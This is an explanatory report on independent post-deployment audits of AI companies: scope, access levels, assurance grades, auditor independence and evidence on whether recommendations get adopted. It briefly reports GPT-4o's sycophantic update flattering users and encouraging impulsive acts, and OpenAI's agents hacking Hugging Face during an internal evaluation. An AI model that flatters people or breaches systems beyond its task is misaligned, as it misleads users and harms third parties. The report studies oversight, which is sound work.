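# Independent audits of deployed AI models and what becomes of their recommendations

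## What a post-deployment audit is and how one without penalties is meant to work

A post-deployment audit of an AI model is an outside examination of a system that people already use. The auditor works from stated questions or criteria and writes a report, which normally contains recommendations to the auditee (the company or body being examined). The practice is new in AI and mostly voluntary. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law yet requires third-party evaluation, but six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, pledged in September 2026 to have an outside auditor or evaluator look at their safety practices.

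An episode from 2025 shows why someone might want to examine a model after its release. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version became noticeably sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes behaviour that went beyond flattery into endorsing doubts, feeding anger and encouraging impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes its admission that it had discussed the risk for a while but had no specific deployment evaluations to track it. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's further admissions that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and that the release notes had too little information about the changes.

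The product changed after launch, people relied on it in a way the company had not focused on, and outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the update got through. More testing before the original launch would not have helped much. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an industry of private auditors. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust models and the software around them and users change their habits. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions fail.

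### Before release, inside the company, in public

Pre-release testing happens while the company is still deciding whether to ship, and it is usually rushed. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An audit after public release has no launch deadline, and the auditor can use logs and complaints to study what real users did. But it comes too late to stop the launch, and some of the harm may already have happened.

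Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Developers increasingly use their strongest models this way to automate their own AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on these models' capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that when a public product misbehaves, people notice and companies often respond, whereas internal use produces no such signals.

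The word "deployed" is ambiguous in an audit's title. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it reviewed could extend beyond public or commercial release, and some explicitly included internal use. An audit that covers only the public product can miss the company's most capable system if that system is used only internally, so the auditor and the company need to agree in writing on which uses the audit covers.

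### Audit, evaluation, investigation, assurance

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Sending ChatGPT a thousand questions and counting the flattering answers would count. Verification confirms a specific claim, for example that OpenAI restored the older version. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives others grounds to believe that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. An audit may contain dozens of evaluations, but a single evaluation is not an audit, because a score means little until someone has decided what score would be good enough.

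An incident investigation examines what happened in a particular failure and why, so the failure largely determines its scope. For example, after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days to produce METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

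The word "assurance" is also confusing, because researchers use it in different senses. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow it from business accounting for a review that covers both processes and outcomes, continues throughout a system's life and aims to improve the system. They define audits as more punitive reviews of outcomes, done mostly after deployment, though they acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" to cover much of the same ground. On their definitions, a post-deployment audit without penalties combines the timing of an audit with the constructive aim of an assurance review. Brundage and colleagues use "assurance" for how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in an audit's conclusions, which they grade on four levels. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice in AI. At the highest, which nobody can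 yet reach, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

### One review from start to finish

OpenAI examined the sycophancy update itself. Suppose instead that an outside team had done it, under an agreement with no penalties attached.

A review needs a trigger, and in this case the rollback would be enough. Brundage and colleagues want reviews after serious incidents, major training runs and new releases. They also want periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as governance, and automated monitoring of things that change daily.

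The auditor and the company would then write down the questions. Tests can answer some, such as whether the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, while others, such as whether the company followed its own release procedure, require records. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, lists useful questions: whether the system is fit for its actual context of use, whether controls and performance are as claimed, and whether an internal reviewer with real authority is independent of development. Setting the scope is also the stage at which the company being audited can do the most damage unnoticed. Human rights groups accused Facebook executives of delaying and narrowing a human rights assessment the company had commissioned of its role in India, according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

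For this review the team would need people who can test language models, someone who understands how flattery affects a vulnerable user, and someone used to reading an organisation's paperwork. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods between industry jobs and audit jobs. But Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point in their careers.

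The team would then want access to both versions of the model, the internal test results and the approval emails, as well as interviews with whoever signed off. Brundage and colleagues list much more, including compute records, board minutes, attendance at meetings and casual conversation with employees. They propose letting part of the team read material that is too sensitive to leave the building on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

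The team drafts its findings, each with its evidence and the conditions under which it holds, and the company checks the draft for factual errors. The company may also have a right to redact certain information before publication, such as a detail that would help an attacker. The auditor should keep editorial control, which is the final say over wording and conclusions, because without it the report is effectively the company's. Readers can't see what a company has removed, so the auditor should tell them whether it mattered. The report on the Hugging Face incident opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to the conclusions.

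Recommendations should be specific enough that somebody can check later whether they were followed. "Run a sycophancy evaluation on every update and hold the release if it fails" is specific enough to check, unlike "Take sycophancy more seriously." OpenAI made a similar promise on its own when it said that behavioural problems should block a launch.

The company replies in writing to each recommendation, and the auditor follows up. The usual tool is a recommendation tracker, which publicly records each recommendation, the recipient's reply and a closure status such as open, closed as acceptable or closed as unacceptable. Accident investigators already grade replies in public. After a 2025 mid-air collision, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called 11 of 33 answers from the aviation regulator "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety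 recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). AI has no settled equivalent. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports.

### Why leave out the penalties

A non-punitive review assigns no legal blame or penalty and exists to prevent a recurrence. The reasoning is that the person who skipped a test is the best witness to why it was easy to skip, and will say less if the answer could get them fired or sued. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, said the board had not blamed individual pilots or controllers for another reason: "human error is a symptom of a system that needs to be redesigned" (CBS News, *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash*).

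BSA, a software trade group, told NTIA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would lead them to examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. BSA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion. NTIA still agreed that outside pressure may well undermine rigorous self-examination, but said self-assessment alone is unlikely to be enough because people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving.

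An auditor without penalties gives up the power to compel in exchange for candour. Nobody has to hand over a document or withdraw a model, and a company that dislikes the advice can ignore it. After its 2020 civil rights audit, Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them. A commentator in Accounting Today objects that "A recommendation is not a consequence" and argues that findings need effects that do not depend on the company's cooperation. The factual question in dispute is whether people who feel safe disclose and then fix more problems than a threat would have forced into the open.

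In a "non-punitive" audit, the auditor imposes no penalties, but a court or regulator can still read the published report. Brundage and colleagues see this as one of the benefits of auditing, since audits could help assign liability after an incident or help clear a company that behaved well. It also discourages candour, because an engineer who expects to see the interview notes in a lawsuit will be more guarded. Brundage and colleagues' partial remedy is a safe harbor, a legal protection that reduces penalties for organisations that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases.

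### Independence, access and enforcement

An audit is independent if the auditor is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. People often use the phrase "independent audit" as though it settled how good the audit was, but an independent auditor may have been able to examine very little, and may lack enforcement power, the legal authority to compel evidence or change, or to penalise refusal.

Audits often have one of the three without the others. A university researcher who tests ChatGPT through its public interface is independent but has hardly any access. Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access at Anthropic, but NPR points out that another part of Anthropic has a separate business relationship with Accenture. The German Marshall Fund's paper judges that Facebook's civil rights auditors were independent enough, but no mechanism existed to enforce their recommendations. The paper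 also describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted, which had legal backing because it was of a kind that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires in its settlements. The assessment suggested perfect compliance during a period in which courts had ruled against several of the company's services. Reviews of this type measure a firm against its own goals, so they can be weak even when the law requires them.

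Access has its own gradations.

An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. That would be enough to show that the April update flattered people more than its predecessor, if the auditor could still query both. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system.

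With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes as it runs). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) says this access lets auditors run stronger attacks, interpret the model more fully, and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples).

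Contextual access covers a model's logs and training records, along with the developer's internal documents and staff. Casper and colleagues call most of this "outside-the-box" access. In the sycophancy case, an auditor would need it to learn who approved the update and what the internal tests had shown.

Definitions of access levels vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically excludes the training data, whereas Brundage and colleagues include it and add a "gray-box" level for partial views, such as a model's written reasoning steps. An auditor who wants readers to understand a result should list the items examined.

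### What the word "audit" promises

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, ran early tests on GPT-4 and Claude, and some people came to think of it as an auditor. METR said it had audited neither model and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. Nondisclosure agreements covered all of the work, and METR had no right or responsibility to share its findings outside the companies. No one had formally committed to using the results in deployment decisions.

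METR also lacked the access for a proper evaluation of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's account of the tests, which refers to METR as the Alignment Research Center, its home at the time, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and both differences were relevant to the abilities being tested. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would need experiments on the final model, with the testers doing their own fine-tuning.

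By contrast, in the review described above, METR had a team and some findings but no right to publish them, and the company did not have to reply. These limits don't make the testing bad, but a customer or legislator who hears that somebody "audited" GPT-4 may infer more than the review supports. The German Marshall Fund's paper uses the term "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, for companies profiting from such an inference. Even a sound audit only provides information, and *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) stresses that others still have to understand it and act on it.

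The kinds of evidence on whether companies act on audit recommendations have different strengths. Theorists can work out when a company would have reason to follow advice it is free to ignore, but not whether any company does. Experiments, usually in other industries, can isolate a single cause, such as who pays the auditor. Records of past recommendations cover many years and real recipients, but they don't show what the recipients would have done without the advice. Surveys and interviews help establish who does the work and on what terms, to the extent that people can be trusted to describe their own profession. Case reports from AI companies are closest to the subject, but there are few of them, and the companies decided much of what the reviewers could see. Legal texts establish what a company must do, but not whether it complies.

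## Theory: scope, independence and why a company might follow advice it can ignore

Someone who commissions an audit of ChatGPT has to decide what the auditor should examine. It could be the model, the trained network that produces the text, or the product, which combines the model with instructions, filters, memory and tools such as web search. The auditor could also examine OpenAI itself, including its unreleased systems and how it decides what to release.

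Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the company. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. An audit might, for example, clear the public product but miss a riskier internal system. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it when other software chains many of its actions together. A company may also guard its public service well but protect the model's weights badly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without any of the safeguards.

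They also want auditors to look at the company's computing hardware, since computing power that nobody can account for may point to an undisclosed training run. Governance matters because an auditor who knows what pressures a document's writers were under can judge how far to trust it.

They would cover the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage of the company's models and data, and harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. Flattery like GPT-4o's probably belongs with emotional dependence, which, by their reading, California's and New York's frontier AI laws leave out.

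Auditing a whole company is difficult because the job is so large. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed audit systems in fields from finance to food safety and concluded that vague mandates produce results that are hard to act on. It suggests that an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination, rather than "Is there bias?" But a narrow scope also makes it easier for a company to hide problems. The paper describes a voluntary audit of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. The audit reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

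Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus on one area, provided it relates its conclusions to the company as a whole. The sensible arrangement is probably for someone other than the company to choose a series of narrow questions with the whole company in mind.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, wants verifiers to examine the product. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of the group compares verification to a crash test and says it is not an audit of whether a lab kept its word. Such a test of ChatGPT might well have caught the sycophancy, but it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal evaluation.

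### Why a finding ages

A developer can change how a product behaves without changing the model, by rewriting the instructions, adding a tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model. Training an updated model may change more. Either way, the auditor's measurements describe a system that people no longer use, and the auditor may not know it.

Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certification would therefore have to name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it rests on, and would lapse when any of these changed materially. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but AI auditing has no equivalent for, say, a modest gain in a model's abilities.

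Advice to adjust a filter on GPT-4o becomes pointless once OpenAI retires the model, but advice to test every update for sycophancy still applies to later models. A company can also adopt a recommendation and then undo it in the next update without telling anyone, so a tracker that marks a recommendation as closed should record which version the auditor checked.

### How much confidence an audit can give

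Brundage and colleagues define four grades of confidence, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
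| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings, decision records, interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, policies that staff ignore in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
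| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full access, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They describe the costs as very uncertain. The 2027 dates assume that heavy investment starts soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

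In the sycophancy case, an AAL-1 audit could not reliably show whether OpenAI had followed its own release procedure, because the auditor takes the company's documents largely at face value. Answering that question would require an AAL-2 audit. A voluntary audit could in principle reach AAL-3, but the company would have to let outsiders examine anything they liked for years, and it could change its mind when the findings became uncomfortable.

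Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The levels are also only roughly defined so far. Brundage and colleagues write that someone still has to measure whether two auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods, and a ban on lead auditors directly owning shares in the company they examine. The pool of relevant experts is small and many of them hold shares in AI companies, so a recent employee could still do a narrow technical task on a larger team, but could not lead it. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, since every auditor would ask for the same access and reporting rights.

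Payment is harder to fix. An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but even then an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. So few companies build frontier AI that a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below such a limit. Brundage and colleagues call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

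Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors would address this leniency, but each new auditor would have to learn the company from scratch, and the evidence on rotation is mixed.

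They also warn that a "third-party" audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has few obligations afterwards.

Raji and colleagues therefore propose an audit oversight board for AI. Their precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies. An AI board would set the expected scope and standards of audits, decide whether auditors must rotate or may sell other services to their clients, and discipline auditors who break the rules. It could also vet auditors before they see proprietary systems. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body, which might check an audit by having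 a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

Raji and colleagues prefer that auditors be accredited, typically by a professional body, rather than licensed by the government. They argue that licensing reduces the supply of services, and the studies they found of accountants, dentists and teachers show little consistent gain in quality from it. The evidence for training is stronger. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, but a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

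A board with limited staff also has to decide whom to audit. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system through which anyone could report harm from an algorithm, so that repeated complaints would direct auditors to likely problems. The US Food and Drug Administration uses reports about drugs and devices in this way, and one study found that complaints about nursing homes predicted their results at later inspections. Complaints are a skewed sample, however, because some groups file fewer of them. For example, people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. The system would therefore have to seek out reports from people who rarely file them.

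Such a system would do little about internal deployment, which the public cannot see. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), the head of Fathom and a professor at Johns Hopkins, wrote after the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that the public knew about them only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, but the public still depended on OpenAI to learn whose agents they were.

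### Licensed private verifiers and the rating agencies

Fathom proposes a market of licensed private verifiers. The theory comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023); Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current, while industry bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their proposal, the government would state the outcome it wants and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies would have to hire one, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because the licence would set the standard.

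In one of their examples, on biological weapons, the government might ask for high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get a model to help terrorists make dangerous toxins. A group of experts would decide which red-teaming firms (firms that attack a model to find its weaknesses) could provide that confidence, and would keep re-examining them after licensing. Developers would have to sign a contract with a licensed firm by a set date.

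Others have adapted the idea. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that competing private bodies write standards, evaluate models and monitor companies. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which companies opt in and get a trusted signal and more legal clarity in return. Connecticut has enacted a pilot.

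In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave like credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, doing the minimum the government defines as quickly and cheaply as they can. Those agencies had government certification too, and banks paid them to grade packages of loans. If someone at one agency doubted that a package deserved the top grade, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Strictness would have lost an agency business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

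Hadfield and Clark's scheme has some defences against this. The government would audit the private regulators and could suspend or revoke their licences. It might also cap each one's share of the market so that several survive. The cap matters because, as Scholl notes, governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few.

The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can tell a lax verifier from a strict one. It can count crashes for self-driving cars, but bioterrorism is so rare that a careless verifier could go for years without a visible failure, which is roughly the position the rating agencies were in. The government would therefore have to test the verifiers' methods directly, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this would need technical expertise. A shortage of that expertise was the reason for the scheme, though judging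 a few verifiers may take less of it than regulating every developer.

A regulator could also assign verifiers to companies at random, which would end the shopping. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers innovate. I don't

 think this is fatal, because the regulator could send more clients to the verifiers that did best in its own tests, and they would then compete to impress the regulator.

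The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes replacing the verifiers with mandatory liability insurance, because an insurer that approves a dangerous developer could lose its own money. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance is unlikely to make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause unless the law also holds them liable for it. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

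The comparison with rating agencies is weaker for a review that ends in recommendations. Banks shopped around for ratings because a top grade helped them sell loans, and a list of things to fix doesn't offer that benefit. But companies would be tempted to shop around for auditors if a clean report earned them something, such as a government contract or protection from lawsuits.

### When a company would follow the advice

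None of these designs explains why a company would act on a recommendation when refusal carries no penalty. A simple model helps to show what might matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a company adopts a recommendation when

private benefit + (chance that outsiders notice a refusal × reputational cost of refusing) > cost of adopting.

Suppose adopting a recommendation has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 10, and a refusal that outsiders notice has a reputational cost of 8. If outsiders have a 0.5 chance of noticing, the benefit plus the expected reputational cost is 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than 10, so the company refuses. If a public tracker raises the chance to 0.9, the sum is 3 + 7.2 = 10.2 and the company adopts. The break-even chance is 0.875. If the cost of adopting is instead 40, perhaps because the auditor wants the company to hold back a major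 release, the sum reaches only 11 even when everyone notices the refusal, so no tracker is enough.

With these numbers, the model predicts that tracking changes the company's decision only when the cost of adopting a recommendation is between 7 and 10.2. Above 10.2 the company would decline even with tracking. Below 7 it would adopt even without tracking, so a high adoption rate for very cheap recommendations is not evidence that tracking works. A fair test would compare recommendations of similar cost with and without tracking.

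A company can accept a recommendation in public and then do nothing, and a published tracker will show this only if somebody checks. Raji and colleagues note that repeated audits showed Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

The reputational cost in the model is the extra damage a company suffers by refusing a recommendation. If publishing the flaw does most of the damage, the company suffers whether or not it fixes the problem, so it has less reason to fix it. US audit-firm inspections avoid this because the PCAOB does not publish the defects it finds if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A 12-month delay would work badly for AI, since users could spend most of a year with a flaw that only the company and the auditor knew about.

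Refusing a recommendation also hurts a company's reputation only if somebody cares about the refusal. The Decoder's report on the launch of AVERI, the auditing institute Brundage founded, suggests that business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits without a government mandate. But Brundage and colleagues concede that some frontier developers hardly sell to businesses or have no product on the market. For those companies, refusing may do almost no damage to their reputation.

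An audit may also work by convincing the company that a fix is worth more than it thought. If the auditor shows that the fix is worth 7 to the company instead of 3, the left side is 11 even at a 0.5 chance of notice, and the company adopts the fix without a tracker. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Either persuasion or pressure could explain those fixes.

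### Whether immunity removes the motive

The counter-theory is that companies fix problems largely because they fear paying for the damage, so shielding them from liability also removes their reason to follow advice. In the model, avoided lawsuits are part of the private benefit of 3. Suppose they account for 2 of it. If a company gets immunity in exchange for accepting an audit, the benefit falls to 1, and at a 0.9 chance of notice the left side is 8.2. The company now refuses advice that it would have followed, and it would refuse even if notice were certain, because the total would reach only 9.

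This objection applies to some penalty-free reviews more than others. A rule that keeps engineers' interviews with the auditor out of court protects candour and leaves the company liable to anyone it harms, whereas a shield against victims' claims removes that liability. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest where users knowingly misuse a model in ways that the best safeguards could not have prevented.

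Defenders of immunity can reply that the model assumes the auditor already knows what to recommend. Suppose a company's staff would reveal eight serious problems under protection but only four under threat of a lawsuit. If the threat makes the company fix all four, the protected review is better only if the company fixes more than four of the eight. That is plausible if most of the fixes are cheap, and unlikely if most of them would delay a product.

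## Experiments on auditor pay, feedback without sanctions and protected reporting

The causal evidence on audits comes from outside AI. Economists have used random assignment to study audits of polluting factories in India and town governments in Brazil, and medical researchers have run hundreds of trials of performance feedback for doctors. The evidence on protected reporting is weaker and consists mostly of before-and-after comparisons in air traffic control.

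### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The randomised trial that Raji and colleagues cite in favour of a common pool took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a scheme that a court set up in 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions, recommends improvements and files a report with the state regulator. The scheme has safeguards on paper. For example, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off firms that file false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, write that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed in conversation that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit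 of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and left about half of them under the existing rules. For the others, they changed four things over 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the readings were.
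- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors had been making numbers up. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and 7% above it. In repeat measurements, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement wasn't caused by the new rules attracting more honest firms.

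Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with the new auditors, mostly because of cleaner waste water (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

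Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator behaves. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70% when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The plants that cleaned up were the ones likely to face serious penalties if their pollution was reported honestly.

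The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more accurately when they are independently selected, paid and checked. But the plants probably acted on those reports because they feared the regulator, which would weaken the case for penalty-free review. The auditors also advised plants on pollution control, but the study measured the accuracy of the reports and the level of pollution, so it can't show whether any plant took the advice because it found it useful.

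The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered. Duflo and colleagues introduced them together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, and they think the parts depend on each other. Plants could still choose lenient auditors if a central fund paid for audits without random assignment, and auditors could accept higher pay and still report inaccurately if nobody repeated their measurements. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. An AI audit scheme that copied only the central fund would rely on a part of the package that nobody has tested alone.

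An AI scheme that copied the whole package would need findings that a second team can reproduce. In Gujarat, the repeat measurement typically came ten days after the audit and used the same equipment at the same outlet. A second team could repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks in much the same way if the company kept that exact version available. It could not check a judgement about whether managers put pressure on the safety team this way, so a bonus for accuracy would push auditors towards whatever is easy to measure.

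The scheme would also need enough auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat sample. If three qualified firms served six AI companies, a random draw would still stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor, but each firm would know that it would soon audit the same company again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments lasting more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and that seems right for AI.

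### Feedback that the recipient can ignore

A method in medicine called audit and feedback is closer to a review without penalties. Someone measures how often a clinician follows good practice, such as prescribing the right drug, and shows the clinician the result. The method relies mostly on clinicians wanting to improve once they see how often they fall short.

*Audit and feedback*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, covers 292 randomised trials. In 81% of them, the recipients were physicians. The current version is dated 2026 but only analyses trials up to June 2020. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2026) report identical results in *Efectos sobre la práctica profesional de las auditorías con retroalimentación*, a Spanish summary of the 2025 edition by the same reviewers.

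The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, enough to raise the share of patients getting the recommended treatment from, say, 60% to about 63%. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so at least a quarter showed no gain. An average weighted toward larger trials was higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

These modest figures probably overstate the effect of feedback alone. Most of the trials combined it with something else, usually training or reminders, and trials with more of these additions found larger effects. The reviewers also judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

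Some kinds of feedback did better than others. Effects were larger when:

- the data described the individual's own practice and not the team's;
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark, since comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference;
- a respected colleague who already knew the recipient was involved;
- the feedback involved some interaction, and not only a document or a lecture;
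- the recipient got help in responding and a specific plan for improvement.

Gains were also larger where performance started low. They were smaller where the feedback was repeated, which surprised the reviewers. Most of these findings come from comparing trials that differ in many ways, so they are weaker than the overall result. For instance, researchers may have repeated the feedback where the problem was hard to fix. A smaller set of trials tested versions of feedback against each other, and their results support comparing people with their peers and making the most important items easy to spot.

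AI auditors write to companies, and feedback to whole institutions has a less encouraging record in at least one case. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* tracked rehabilitation providers before and after they received their own audit results next to a benchmark. The indicators with the most room for improvement did not improve significantly. Earlier studies it cites suggest why: staff thought their scores were good enough, did not consider the indicator important, thought it impossible to improve, or lacked support from their organisation. An AI company might give similar reasons in reply to a recommendation.

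Getting people to stop doing something may be harder still. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies of feedback meant to reduce care that does patients little good. Feedback lowered the odds of giving such care by about 18%, but the evidence was of low certainty. The predicted effect in a new study ranges from roughly halving the odds to raising them by 40%. A developer that follows a recommendation to stop training on users' conversations or to hold back a release must show the same kind of restraint, usually at a much higher cost.

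If the medical effect carried over to AI unchanged, which is a generous assumption, a company that received 20 recommendations would adopt about half a recommendation more at the median gain of 2.7 percentage points, and a little over one more at the average gain of 6.2 points. If companies would otherwise adopt 60% of recommendations, a conventional trial would need roughly 950 recommendations with feedback and 950 without it to detect a 6.2-point gain reliably. In practice it would need more, because recommendations to one company tend to be adopted or ignored together. Finding no effect, or a small one, in a pilot with three or four AI companies would therefore be nearly uninformative.

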